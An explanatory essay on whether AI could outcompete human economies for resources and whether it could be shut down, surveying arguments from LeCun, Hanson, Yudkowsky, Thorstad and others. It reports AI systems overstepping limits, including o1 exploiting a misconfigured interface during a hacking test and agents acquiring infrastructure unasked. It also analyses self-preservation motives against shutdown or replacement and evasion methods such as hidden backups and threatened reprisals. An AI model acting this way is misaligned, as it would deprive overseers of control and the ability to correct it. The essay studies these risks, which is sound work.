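# Whether an AI competing with humans for resources could threaten humanity, and whether it could be switched off

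## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and philosophers warn that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, and that the worst outcome would be human extinction. A common reply is that an AI would have to compete with human economies for the electricity, chips and labour it runs on, which those economies control, and that people could switch it off if it became dangerous.

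The warning usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the possible gap to the one between people and "frogs or fieldmice", and add that AI systems able to copy themselves could also come to outnumber people. They fear loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain or stop an AI system. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, would be enough to cause this, even without malice.

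### The premises

Written out in steps, the reply looks like this:

1. An AI needs physical resources: electricity, computer chips, buildings to house them and people to maintain them.
2. People control those resources.
3. To get enough of them to threaten humanity, an AI would have to outcompete human economies, and it could not.
4. People would notice a dangerous AI in time to act.
5. Having noticed, they could switch it off.

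Therefore no AI can threaten humanity as a whole.

The last four words of premise 3 are easy to leave out, but the argument fails without them, because having to compete doesn't stop a competitor that wins. Unstated steps are common in this debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of them. Premise 3 also depends on an unstated assumption that threatening humanity takes resources on the scale of an economy, though a biological weapon might take far less.

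Premises 1 to 3 make a claim about resources, and premises 4 and 5 make a separate claim about shutdown. The argument needs both, so a critic has to refute only one. If an AI could never obtain what it needed to do great harm, being unable to switch it off would matter little. If people could always spot a dangerous system and stop it, AI could run half the economy without threatening anyone's survival.

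That makes the argument look stronger than it may be, because its halves could fail together. Suppose each had a 90% chance of holding. If they failed independently, both would fail in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If they always failed together, both would fail in 10% of cases. The failures are probably linked, because an AI that had gained its own data centres would be both richer and harder to switch off.

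### What there is to switch off

When a man asks the assistant on his phone to move a dentist's appointment, the phone may do little of the computing. It sends the request to a data centre, a building full of computers with its own power supply and cooling, where a trained AI model produces the response. The model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run it. Each running instance is a copy, and many other copies may be running from the same weights for other people at the same time. The assistant is acting as an agent if it opens the man's calendar, writes to the surgery, picks a new time and checks the confirmation with little direction from him, but not if it only drafts a message for him to send.

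Switching the assistant off can mean several things. The man can press stop, which ends one task. The company that runs the assistant can end the copy serving him and leave the others running. It can also stop every copy on its own machines, though anyone else who has the weights can keep running theirs. Or someone can cut the power to the data centre, which stops everything in the building, including programs unrelated to AI, but not copies in other buildings. None of these steps erases the weights, so somebody could start the model again the next day.

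Premise 5 requires a full shutdown, which means stopping every running copy of a system, whether by software command or by cutting off its network or power. A kill switch, the subject of several proposals in 2026, is a way to do this that is prepared in advance, together with the authority to use it. "Just unplug it" is appealing largely because people picture one machine with one plug.

### From Turing to LeCun

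Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the idea of cutting the power to thinking machines in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing Archive. He told listeners that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humans would feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

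Turing was granting a point for the sake of argument, not claiming that the switch would work. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage. He is therefore part of the idea's history but not really one of its defenders.

The best-known defender today is probably Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The three became known as the "godfathers of A.I." (Fortune, 2023). LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the remark that people now quote in a BBC interview in June 2023. According to Digital Trends, he said that even a highly advanced AI is "going to run on a data center somewhere with an off switch". TechSpot reported that he was talking about an AI about as powerful as a rat's brain. The difference matters because few people doubt that they could switch off an AI that limited.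 But LeCun also called the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping control "just preposterously ridiculous", so applying his remark to highly advanced AI is not unfair to him.

LeCun added that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." That advice applies before an AI is built and doesn't help a company that is already running one. He has also argued that an AI would have no wish to resist. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) traced the impulse to dominate others to a survival instinct, which he said AI lacks because it never had to evolve. He then debated the point in public with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that almost any final goal gives a system reason to seek the same instrumental goals,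 such as energy, money or staying in operation. If the thesis is right, an AI could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several other defences that are just as brief. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company Alphabet, answered a question about AI-caused extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that people would then turn the computers off. Those two sentences give premises 4 and 5. By 2023 he was himself describing AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave "don't build one" as his answer to an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer.

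Schmidt and Pinker do not discuss resources. The collection's fullest defence of that half of the argument comes from Blake Richards and three co-authors, who wrote in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, would recognise this, and would therefore want to preserve humanity, which would be as basic to its existence "as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". To do without people it would need a fully automated economy, which they thought was a long way off. This is a stronger claim than premise 3, because in their account the AI never starts competing, knowing that it would lose its suppliers. They accepted that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, and they urged governments not to build such systems. This concession is important because the dependence they describe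 protects people only from an AI that plans to go on existing and understands what it needs.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defends premise 4 more carefully than Schmidt does. In an interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, he said he expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction. People would presumably learn from the smaller failures. Shah put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a system will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That may be sensible policy, but it does not show that Shah's expectation is wrong.

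The survey is openly hostile to the views it collects and sorts them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", but it separates sceptics, who accept some danger and doubt its extent, from deniers, who dismiss it. Shah is at most a sceptic by that definition. The numbered argument on its own is closer to denial, because its conclusion uses the word "cannot".

### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues assemble the remarks of Pinker, Schmidt and Richards into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They offer it as a plausible reconstruction and do not claim that any one person holds all of it. An AI that threatened humanity, the argument runs, would first have to pass several distinct checkpoints:

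- people decide to build a superintelligence;
- they give up control of the resources it needs;
- the economy becomes fully automated;
- people give the system access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare capabilities;
- they fail to shut it down once it begins to pose a threat.

At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene. So, the argument concludes, they are able to prevent the threat by deciding well.

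Read strictly, that conclusion is modest, because people may not take the opportunities they have. Many of those who issue the warnings would agree that the opportunities exist. Swoboda and colleagues make this point themselves, treating the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in AI development, as a practical use of the checkpoint idea. To rebut the warning, a defender must also claim that people will use the checkpoints and that the checkpoints will still work when they do.

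On the second point, only the decision to build comes before a superintelligence exists. The other four come after, and Swoboda and colleagues find none of them promising, because each relies on underestimating what such a system could do. It could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks. They object to the off switch, as critics usually do, on the grounds that the AI would foresee the attempt. It could place backups of itself in many locations beforehand, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banking that switching it off would do widespread damage. It could also threaten reprisals.

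Much of this follows from the definition. If a superintelligence is defined as far better than people at planning and persuasion, it will probably out-plan them. The reasoning is weaker for a system that is only very good at these things. Planning also does not supply hardware. A backup has to run on somebody's computers, so critics who rely on backups also need to answer the half of the argument about resources.

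In the paper, the decision to build is only a slightly more promising checkpoint. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, developers understand little of how their models work inside, and competition rewards those who play down the risk. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. One of the paper's authors works at the institute that published the letter, but the laboratories' failure to pause is not in dispute. It is fair evidence that laboratories will not stop on request, though they might respond differently to a law or a serious accident.

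### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask instead how humanity might survive. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these premises is false, and they describe four ways it could be. The defenders' remarks fall under different ones.

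| Survival story | What saves humanity | Nearest remark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | None of those above |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Pinker's "don't build one" |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | LeCun on the missing survival instinct |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity | Schmidt and LeCun on switching off |

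The resource half of the argument has no row of its own. It resembles a plateau, except that the barrier is economic and not scientific. Richards and his co-authors take AI's dependence on resources (premise 1) as grounds for peace, but Cappelen and colleagues treat it as a motive for AI to take those resources. They write that AI systems "do not run on magic" but consume large amounts of physical resources, and that because these are scarce, powerful AI systems and people will come into conflict over them.

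Cappelen and colleagues call the idea that humans could switch off a dangerous AI the oversight story, and they think it is unlikely to succeed. Most safety techniques rely on something fallible, they argue, and "there will always be a chance that the shutdown switch fails." Even a small yearly risk becomes large over a long enough period. If the switch had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 3% over 30 years and about 63% over 1,000. They also expect that danger will sometimes outpace safety as new abilities appear, and that developers will use any gains in safety to build stronger systems.

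The argument depends largely on its time span. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity can survive for thousands of years, and few safeguards of any kind would work for that long. The narrower claim that people could switch off the AI systems of the next few decades is far easier to defend, although the worry that new abilities will outpace old safeguards applies to it too.

Their arithmetic also shows how much the risk depends on human oversight, including the ability to switch an AI off. They treat the four stories as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. If the first three layers stay at 50%, raising oversight to 90% reduces the result to 1.25%, while lowering it to 10% increases the result to 11.25%. These inputs are only illustrations.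 The philosopher Leonard Dung has pointed out that the list of stories may be incomplete, which would make the method overstate the danger. In their published responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that the method gives an upper bound. They also accept Dung's suggestion of a fifth story, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones, rather than humans, hold the others in check.

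The two camps disagree more about whether one failure would be final than about values. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast interviews with LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the survey of sceptics, and found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures keeping up with each new danger as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

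## Why would an AI take resources from people rather than trade for them?

Richards and his co-authors expect an AI's need for physical resources to lead to peace with people, while Cappelen and colleagues expect it to lead to conflict. The outcome depends on how much the AI would gain by taking those resources, how much it would lose in the attempt, and how much it could get by trading instead.

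### Why different goals call for the same resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the case for conflict in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument starts from a final goal, something a system pursues for its own sake. Reaching almost any final goal takes energy, matter or computing time, all of which money can buy, so having more of them tends to improve the chance of success. A system that chooses its actions by their effect on its goal therefore has a reason to get more, even if nobody ever mentioned energy or money to it.

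AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026 without any such catastrophe. But Minsky's machine had a single goal and no limit on its effort, and much of the later debate is about whether real systems would be like that.

The argument is that an AI could be a rival to people without being hostile to them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make everything a red cube, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, they are probably still rivals. For the same reason, people would probably be rivals with any AI that wanted to use their power stations for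 something else.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Certain things, such as money and energy, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue them.
- Those agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

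The warning about human extinction depends on the claim that an AI would take resources even when doing so harms people. This doesn't follow from the claim that resources would help the AI achieve its goals. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone defending the warning has to show that an AI would lack such scruples or hold them too weakly to matter.

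There is some evidence for the middle claim. In August 2026 researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, analysed an OpenAI evaluation in which more than 1,200 agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve honestly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, later said that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet infrastructure because it might be generally helpful to the group. Nobody had asked them to do this, and it fits the pattern Omohundro described, though it is far from disempowering humanity.

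Thorstad's evidence that an AI would have scruples is weak. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently in the middle of a long task. His argument about the standard examples of training gone wrong is stronger. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and neglected the chests. As Thorstad says, many of these examples involve very simple systems, and none comes close to the degree of misalignment that the last claim requires.

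### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known attempt to state the argument mathematically is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and it is optimal if no other rule would collect more reward. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well an optimal agent starting there would do on average across many possible reward schemes.

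Suppose each state gives a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever and gets its reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). Each extra option raises the average, but by less than the one before. Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001.

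The theorems work by swapping rewards between states, so they don't require rewards to be random. For example, an agent might have three possible end states, one of which is shutdown, and value them at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six ways to assign those values, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice leads to a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of what another choice offers, then at least as many of the swaps favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward schemes make it best to stay alive, including schemes unrelated to the game's score.

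This result answers the complaint that people expect machines to seek power only because they project human instincts onto them. But it applies to optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture the claim that matters most for competition with people, that agents which give great weight to the future would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

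Thorstad objects that counting reward schemes is a poor guide to which ones developers will build. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward schemes. If that is absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is also a poor guide to what the agent would do about shutdown. The objection damages any forecast that rests on the count alone, but not the mathematics.

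Alexander Turner, the lead author, has since become more doubtful. He writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without someone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He still worries about people who build agents and give them such tasks, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) reconstructs the thesis that they will, using fewer assumptions, and finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in it. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose more power than less. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of situations by power.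 An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants the power to prevent the few very bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor wants the power to bring about the few very good ones. Nobody can predict which situation an agent would prefer without knowing which kind it is.

The exception is absolute power, or something close to it, which attracts almost any agent of the type Tarsney studies. The thesis predicts little when an agent has many strong rivals and grabbing power is risky, but a great deal when it has a good chance of dominating everyone. So it gives some reassurance about AI systems that human economies can easily outcompete, but almost none about the rest.

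Tarsney also notes that one can gain power without taking it from someone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical, concluding that random desires would bias an AI towards certain choices but not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goals are, so the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. It concedes that the size of the effect is an open question, and the theory seems to have got no further. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies how such behaviour develops during training, says the philosophical criticisms "do not dissolve the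 safety concern, but they change the empirical burden."

### Goals with limits

Grace's main objection is that the argument applies to one kind of system, a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on some fixed measure. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculation is too large. She describes a range from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Useful AI systems could be much less extreme than the latter. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and if relentless maximisers do damage, customers have a reason to buy less extreme systems.

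Grace adds that many goals are short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend the time saving up for chess lessons. Even an agent with distant goals has to consider whether getting more resources is worth the effort. Grace would like some good romance, and owning the universe might help, but taking over the universe is "super duper duper expensive and hard". An AI might find it easier than she would, but how much easier is an empirical question that the general argument doesn't settle.

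Grace's comparison with companies is harder to answer. Large corporations have goals that differ from the public's, have abilities no individual has, and seek power, yet few people expect them to exterminate anyone. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons for the difference, such as corporations being made up of people, but she thinks the argument should state them. She considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more strongly against the idea that a superintelligence would pursue a single goal. It claims that having many competing values keeps an intelligent system adaptable, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

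Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, thinks the market will select against AIs with modest goals. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that modest goals may not stay modest, because an AI that tries to do as little work as possible may find it easiest to build a successor without that restraint.

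Yudkowsky's example of a system that "goes hard" is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This shows persistence and a loose respect for boundaries, but not that the model would seek resources without limit, since its goal was a single line of text. Yudkowsky's commercial argument is stronger, because customers pay for persistence and Grace's mild systems have to compete with more persistent ones.

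Another hopeful argument is that even species with conflicting interests often cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves deter other predators. People look after bees, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. The argument concludes that a misaligned AI would most likely treat people in one of these ways, since greater ability would make cooperation and avoidance easier for it, as well as conquest. That last step is weak because the AI's choice would depend on which option became easiest, and greater ability might not make all three easier to the same extent. Being ignored is also not very safe. People have destroyed many rainforest species without any ill will, because they wanted the land.

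### Is there room for everyone?

Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a superintelligence might leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system contains vastly more energy and matter. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors (a Dyson shell) and asks how much energy it would lose by leaving a gap for daylight to reach Earth.

An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up the share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area π*r*², and at Earth's distance *d* the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The share is therefore *r*²/(4*d*²). With a radius of about 6.4 million metres and a distance of about 150 billion metres, this is roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault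 would hardly notice losing $77, but he doesn't send that sum to everyone who wants it.

The comparison shows only that an owner may put even a trivial amount of a resource toward something they want more. Abundant sunlight would save people only if the AI had some reason to spare them. The comparison doesn't establish whether it would have one, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to". And long before any AI could enclose the Sun, it would be using power stations and chip factories on Earth, where most of the resources within reach are ones people already use.

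The small share of resources that people need could also be a reason for an AI to spare them, if it cared about them even slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an AI might have about one part in a trillion of kindness towards people. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that is about 380 terawatts. Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. A trillionth of the Sun's output would cover that more than 400 times over, though growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. But the sunlight that now reaches Earth is about 450 times greater than that trillionth, so an AI that was only this kind might keep people alive without leaving them their planet as it is.

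Critics of the idea reply that weak preferences about people need not be benign. An AI that cared a little about people might want to use them for a purpose they would hate, or to change them into something else. Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can instil concern for people at all, and notes that if they could, the size of the solar system would no longer matter. He seems right about the latter, because abundant resources only reduce how much kindness an AI would need to spare people, and the argument still depends on whether training produces that much.

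### Comparative advantage, and where it stops

Plenty of people get more than $77 from billionaires every day by working for them. Trade doesn't depend on generosity, and an economic result that David Ricardo popularized in the nineteenth century shows that it can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything. People can't hire ants, partly because there is no way to explain the job to them, but people and AI systems can talk to each other and make deals.

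Yudkowsky gives a clear example of comparative advantage before attacking how people use the idea. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

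Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania should therefore specialise in hotdogs, and any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog leaves both countries better off. In Yudkowsky's example, whose arithmetic is correct, they trade at two buns per hotdog. Freedonia makes 60 buns (16 hours) and 15 hotdogs (9 hours), then sends 30 buns to Sylvania. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs (45 hours) and sends 15 to Freedonia. Each country ends up with 30 buns and 30 hotdogs, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

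The result guarantees only that Sylvania does better with trade than without it. If Sylvania's people can work for only 40 hours and need all 30 hotdogs and 30 buns to survive, they fall short even with trade. At the best price Freedonia would accept, 2.25 buns per hotdog, they would have to make 43⅓ hotdogs, which takes 43⅓ hours. The economist Anton Korinek made the same point in an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. He said comparative advantage shows that an exchange can benefit both sides, but "it does not predict that the terms" will let both make a living from it. Wages could fall too low for people to live on.

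The example also depends on Sylvania keeping its land and, as Yudkowsky puts it, on everyone's labour continuing to exist. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay. Ricardo's principle also didn't protect Native Americans, whose land was often worth more to European settlers than trade with them. If an AI could use the sunlight on a wheat field to make something it valued more than anything the farmer could sell it, comparative advantage would not protect the farmer.

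### When taking pays

The condition is easy to write down. Let *T* be what continued trade with people is worth to the AI, *R* what their resources would be worth to it, and *C* what it would cost to take them, including the risk of failure. Leaving people in possession pays only if

*T* ≥ *R* − *C*

Freedonia gains one hour from trade, so *T* is 1. Suppose Sylvania's land would save it another ten hours (*R*) and seizing the land would take four (*C*). Then *R* − *C* is 6, which is more than *T*, and Freedonia would invade if it cared about nothing else. If Sylvania found allies and seizing the land would now take nine and a half hours, *R* − *C* would be 0.5, which is less than *T*, and Freedonia would keep buying hotdogs.

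Most of the arguments so far concern one of these terms. Richards and his co-authors believe that *T* is enormous, because an AI can't run without human labour. Grace's short-term and easily satisfied systems have a small *R*. A little kindness would add to the left-hand side. Law, military deterrence and the power to switch systems off all affect *C* by making it more likely that an AI which tries to take resources will lose what it has. None of these requires the AI to share human values, which is why they appeal to people who doubt that alignment will succeed.

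Greater ability tends to shift every term in favour of taking. An AI that can do more for itself needs people less, which lowers *T*. If it can do more with a megawatt, *R* rises, and better planning and defences lower *C*. How quickly this happens depends on how much of the economy still needs human labour, but the direction is fairly clear. Other AI systems might keep *C* high. Defenders of the trade view expect powerful AIs to enforce future laws, and expect most AIs to support property rights, since a rule that let them rob people today could be turned on them tomorrow. Their opponents answer that very capable AIs might agree among themselves to rob only the humans. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has seen such a society.

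The power to switch an AI off deters it from grabbing resources only if behaving well would spare it. Suppose a successful grab would be worth 100 to an AI, a failed one nothing, and good behaviour 20. The AI would then do better to behave well if people had more than an 80% chance of stopping the grab. But if it expects its owners to shut it down or retrain it soon anyway, good behaviour may be worth almost nothing to it. Then even a 99% chance of failure wouldn't deter it, because a 1% chance of 100 is still better than nothing.

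### Property rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down, and both sides do best by striking first. New legal penalties would change little, because the AI already expects to be turned off.

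They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. A promise not to destroy the other side couldn't be enforced by contract, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Peace depends instead on the prospect of many small deals, all of which a war would end. The numbers below are only an illustration.

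| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. With trade, peace is the best response to peace, because it brings 5 instead of 4. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace also requires each side to believe that the other will hold back. The proposal raises *T* in the inequality.

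Salib and Goldstein considered giving AIs a simpler right, not to be shut down arbitrarily, but rejected it as a way to prevent conflict. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs grew stronger, and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. Trade benefits both sides, so each has a reason to keep trading.

People might have nothing to sell that an AI would want to buy. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI may leave some work to people even when it could do that work better, because its own time has more valuable uses. This holds only while AI labour is scarce. If an AI can start another copy of itself whenever there is work to do, its time is limited only by chips and electricity, the same resources people would be competing with it for. Korinek's point about the terms of trade then applies in full.

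Another objection to giving AIs property rights draws on Grace's work. The money an AI system earns now goes to its owners, and she counts this among the reasons to expect that AIs won't accumulate power quickly. Property rights would remove that obstacle. A misaligned AI with a bank account could legally buy data centres, hire staff and pay lawyers, and its wealth might make it easier to seize resources later. Property rights therefore raise *T* but could also lower *C*, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Enforcement is also a problem. Courts can make a company pay its debts because the state is stronger than the company, but a contract with an AI stronger than the state would have no such backing.

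Salib and Goldstein accept much of this, and say the rights are "not a panacea". They limit the proposal to AIs of moderate power, roughly at human level, which they expect to be the most common in the short and medium term. Weaker systems don't need it, because people can turn them off. Systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, if anyone ever builds them, "may simply not need anything from humans".

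## Could an AI outcompete the human economy, or do without it?

No AI system in 2026 could keep itself running without people. A misaligned AI might end that dependence by building an economy larger than everyone else's, or by having machines do the physical work that people now do for it.

### One project against the rest of the world

The economist Robin Hanson has made perhaps the most careful case that no single AI could outgrow everyone else. He made it in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought one project might start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and end up ruling the world, probably within a few years of its AI reaching human level and possibly within days. Hanson replied that this project would have to improve its software faster than the rest of the world combined, which was already trying as hard as it could.

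In Hanson's view, intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised skills. A broadly capable AI would probably need thousands of these skills, so no single idea could improve them all. Companies that make an improvement usually sell access to it, which pays for their next improvement but also helps their rivals. A secretive project would avoid helping its rivals, but it would lose that income and have to match thousands of other teams on its own. If better software made it easier to write even better software, the rivals would benefit too.

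Hanson expects superintelligence to require thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places, as industry did. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might mistakenly picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make everyone in town bow to him.

Physical capital is at least as widely spread as knowledge. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and tries to acquire more machines, buildings and other productive capital than the rest of the world combined before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company had $1 trillion and nine months left, its capital would have to double every month,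 reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought estimates that capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work, but adds in a later note that faster growth is more plausible if AI has greatly improved its own software by then.

Parts of Hanson's argument now look out of date. He wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and that people were bad at making software that makes more software. Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Hanson's claim that nobody can improve many skills at once also looks weaker. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that AI learned coding, conversation, essay writing and history at about the same time,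 from the same very broad training.

The economic part has held up better. Several companies have models of similar strength, and new methods spread quickly. As Forethought notes, OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Even the Industrial Revolution, which increased Britain's share of world output eightfold, did not make Britain's economy larger than the rest of the world's combined.

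Hanson restated his view in *AI Risk Again* (2023). He expects an economy dominated by AI to double every few months or faster, compared with every 15 years now, but with many ventures growing together. Some would "suffer the equivalent of a coup", in which the AI running the venture escapes its owners' control. If each venture were only a small part of the economy, he argues, people as a whole would still do fine, much as shareholders today put up with managers who enrich themselves at their expense.

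This restatement shows how little of premise 3 Hanson defends. He argues that no single AI project will overtake everyone, but he expects AI as a whole to dominate the economy. People would be safe in that economy only if they kept owning most of it and the AIs in different ventures didn't join forces against them.

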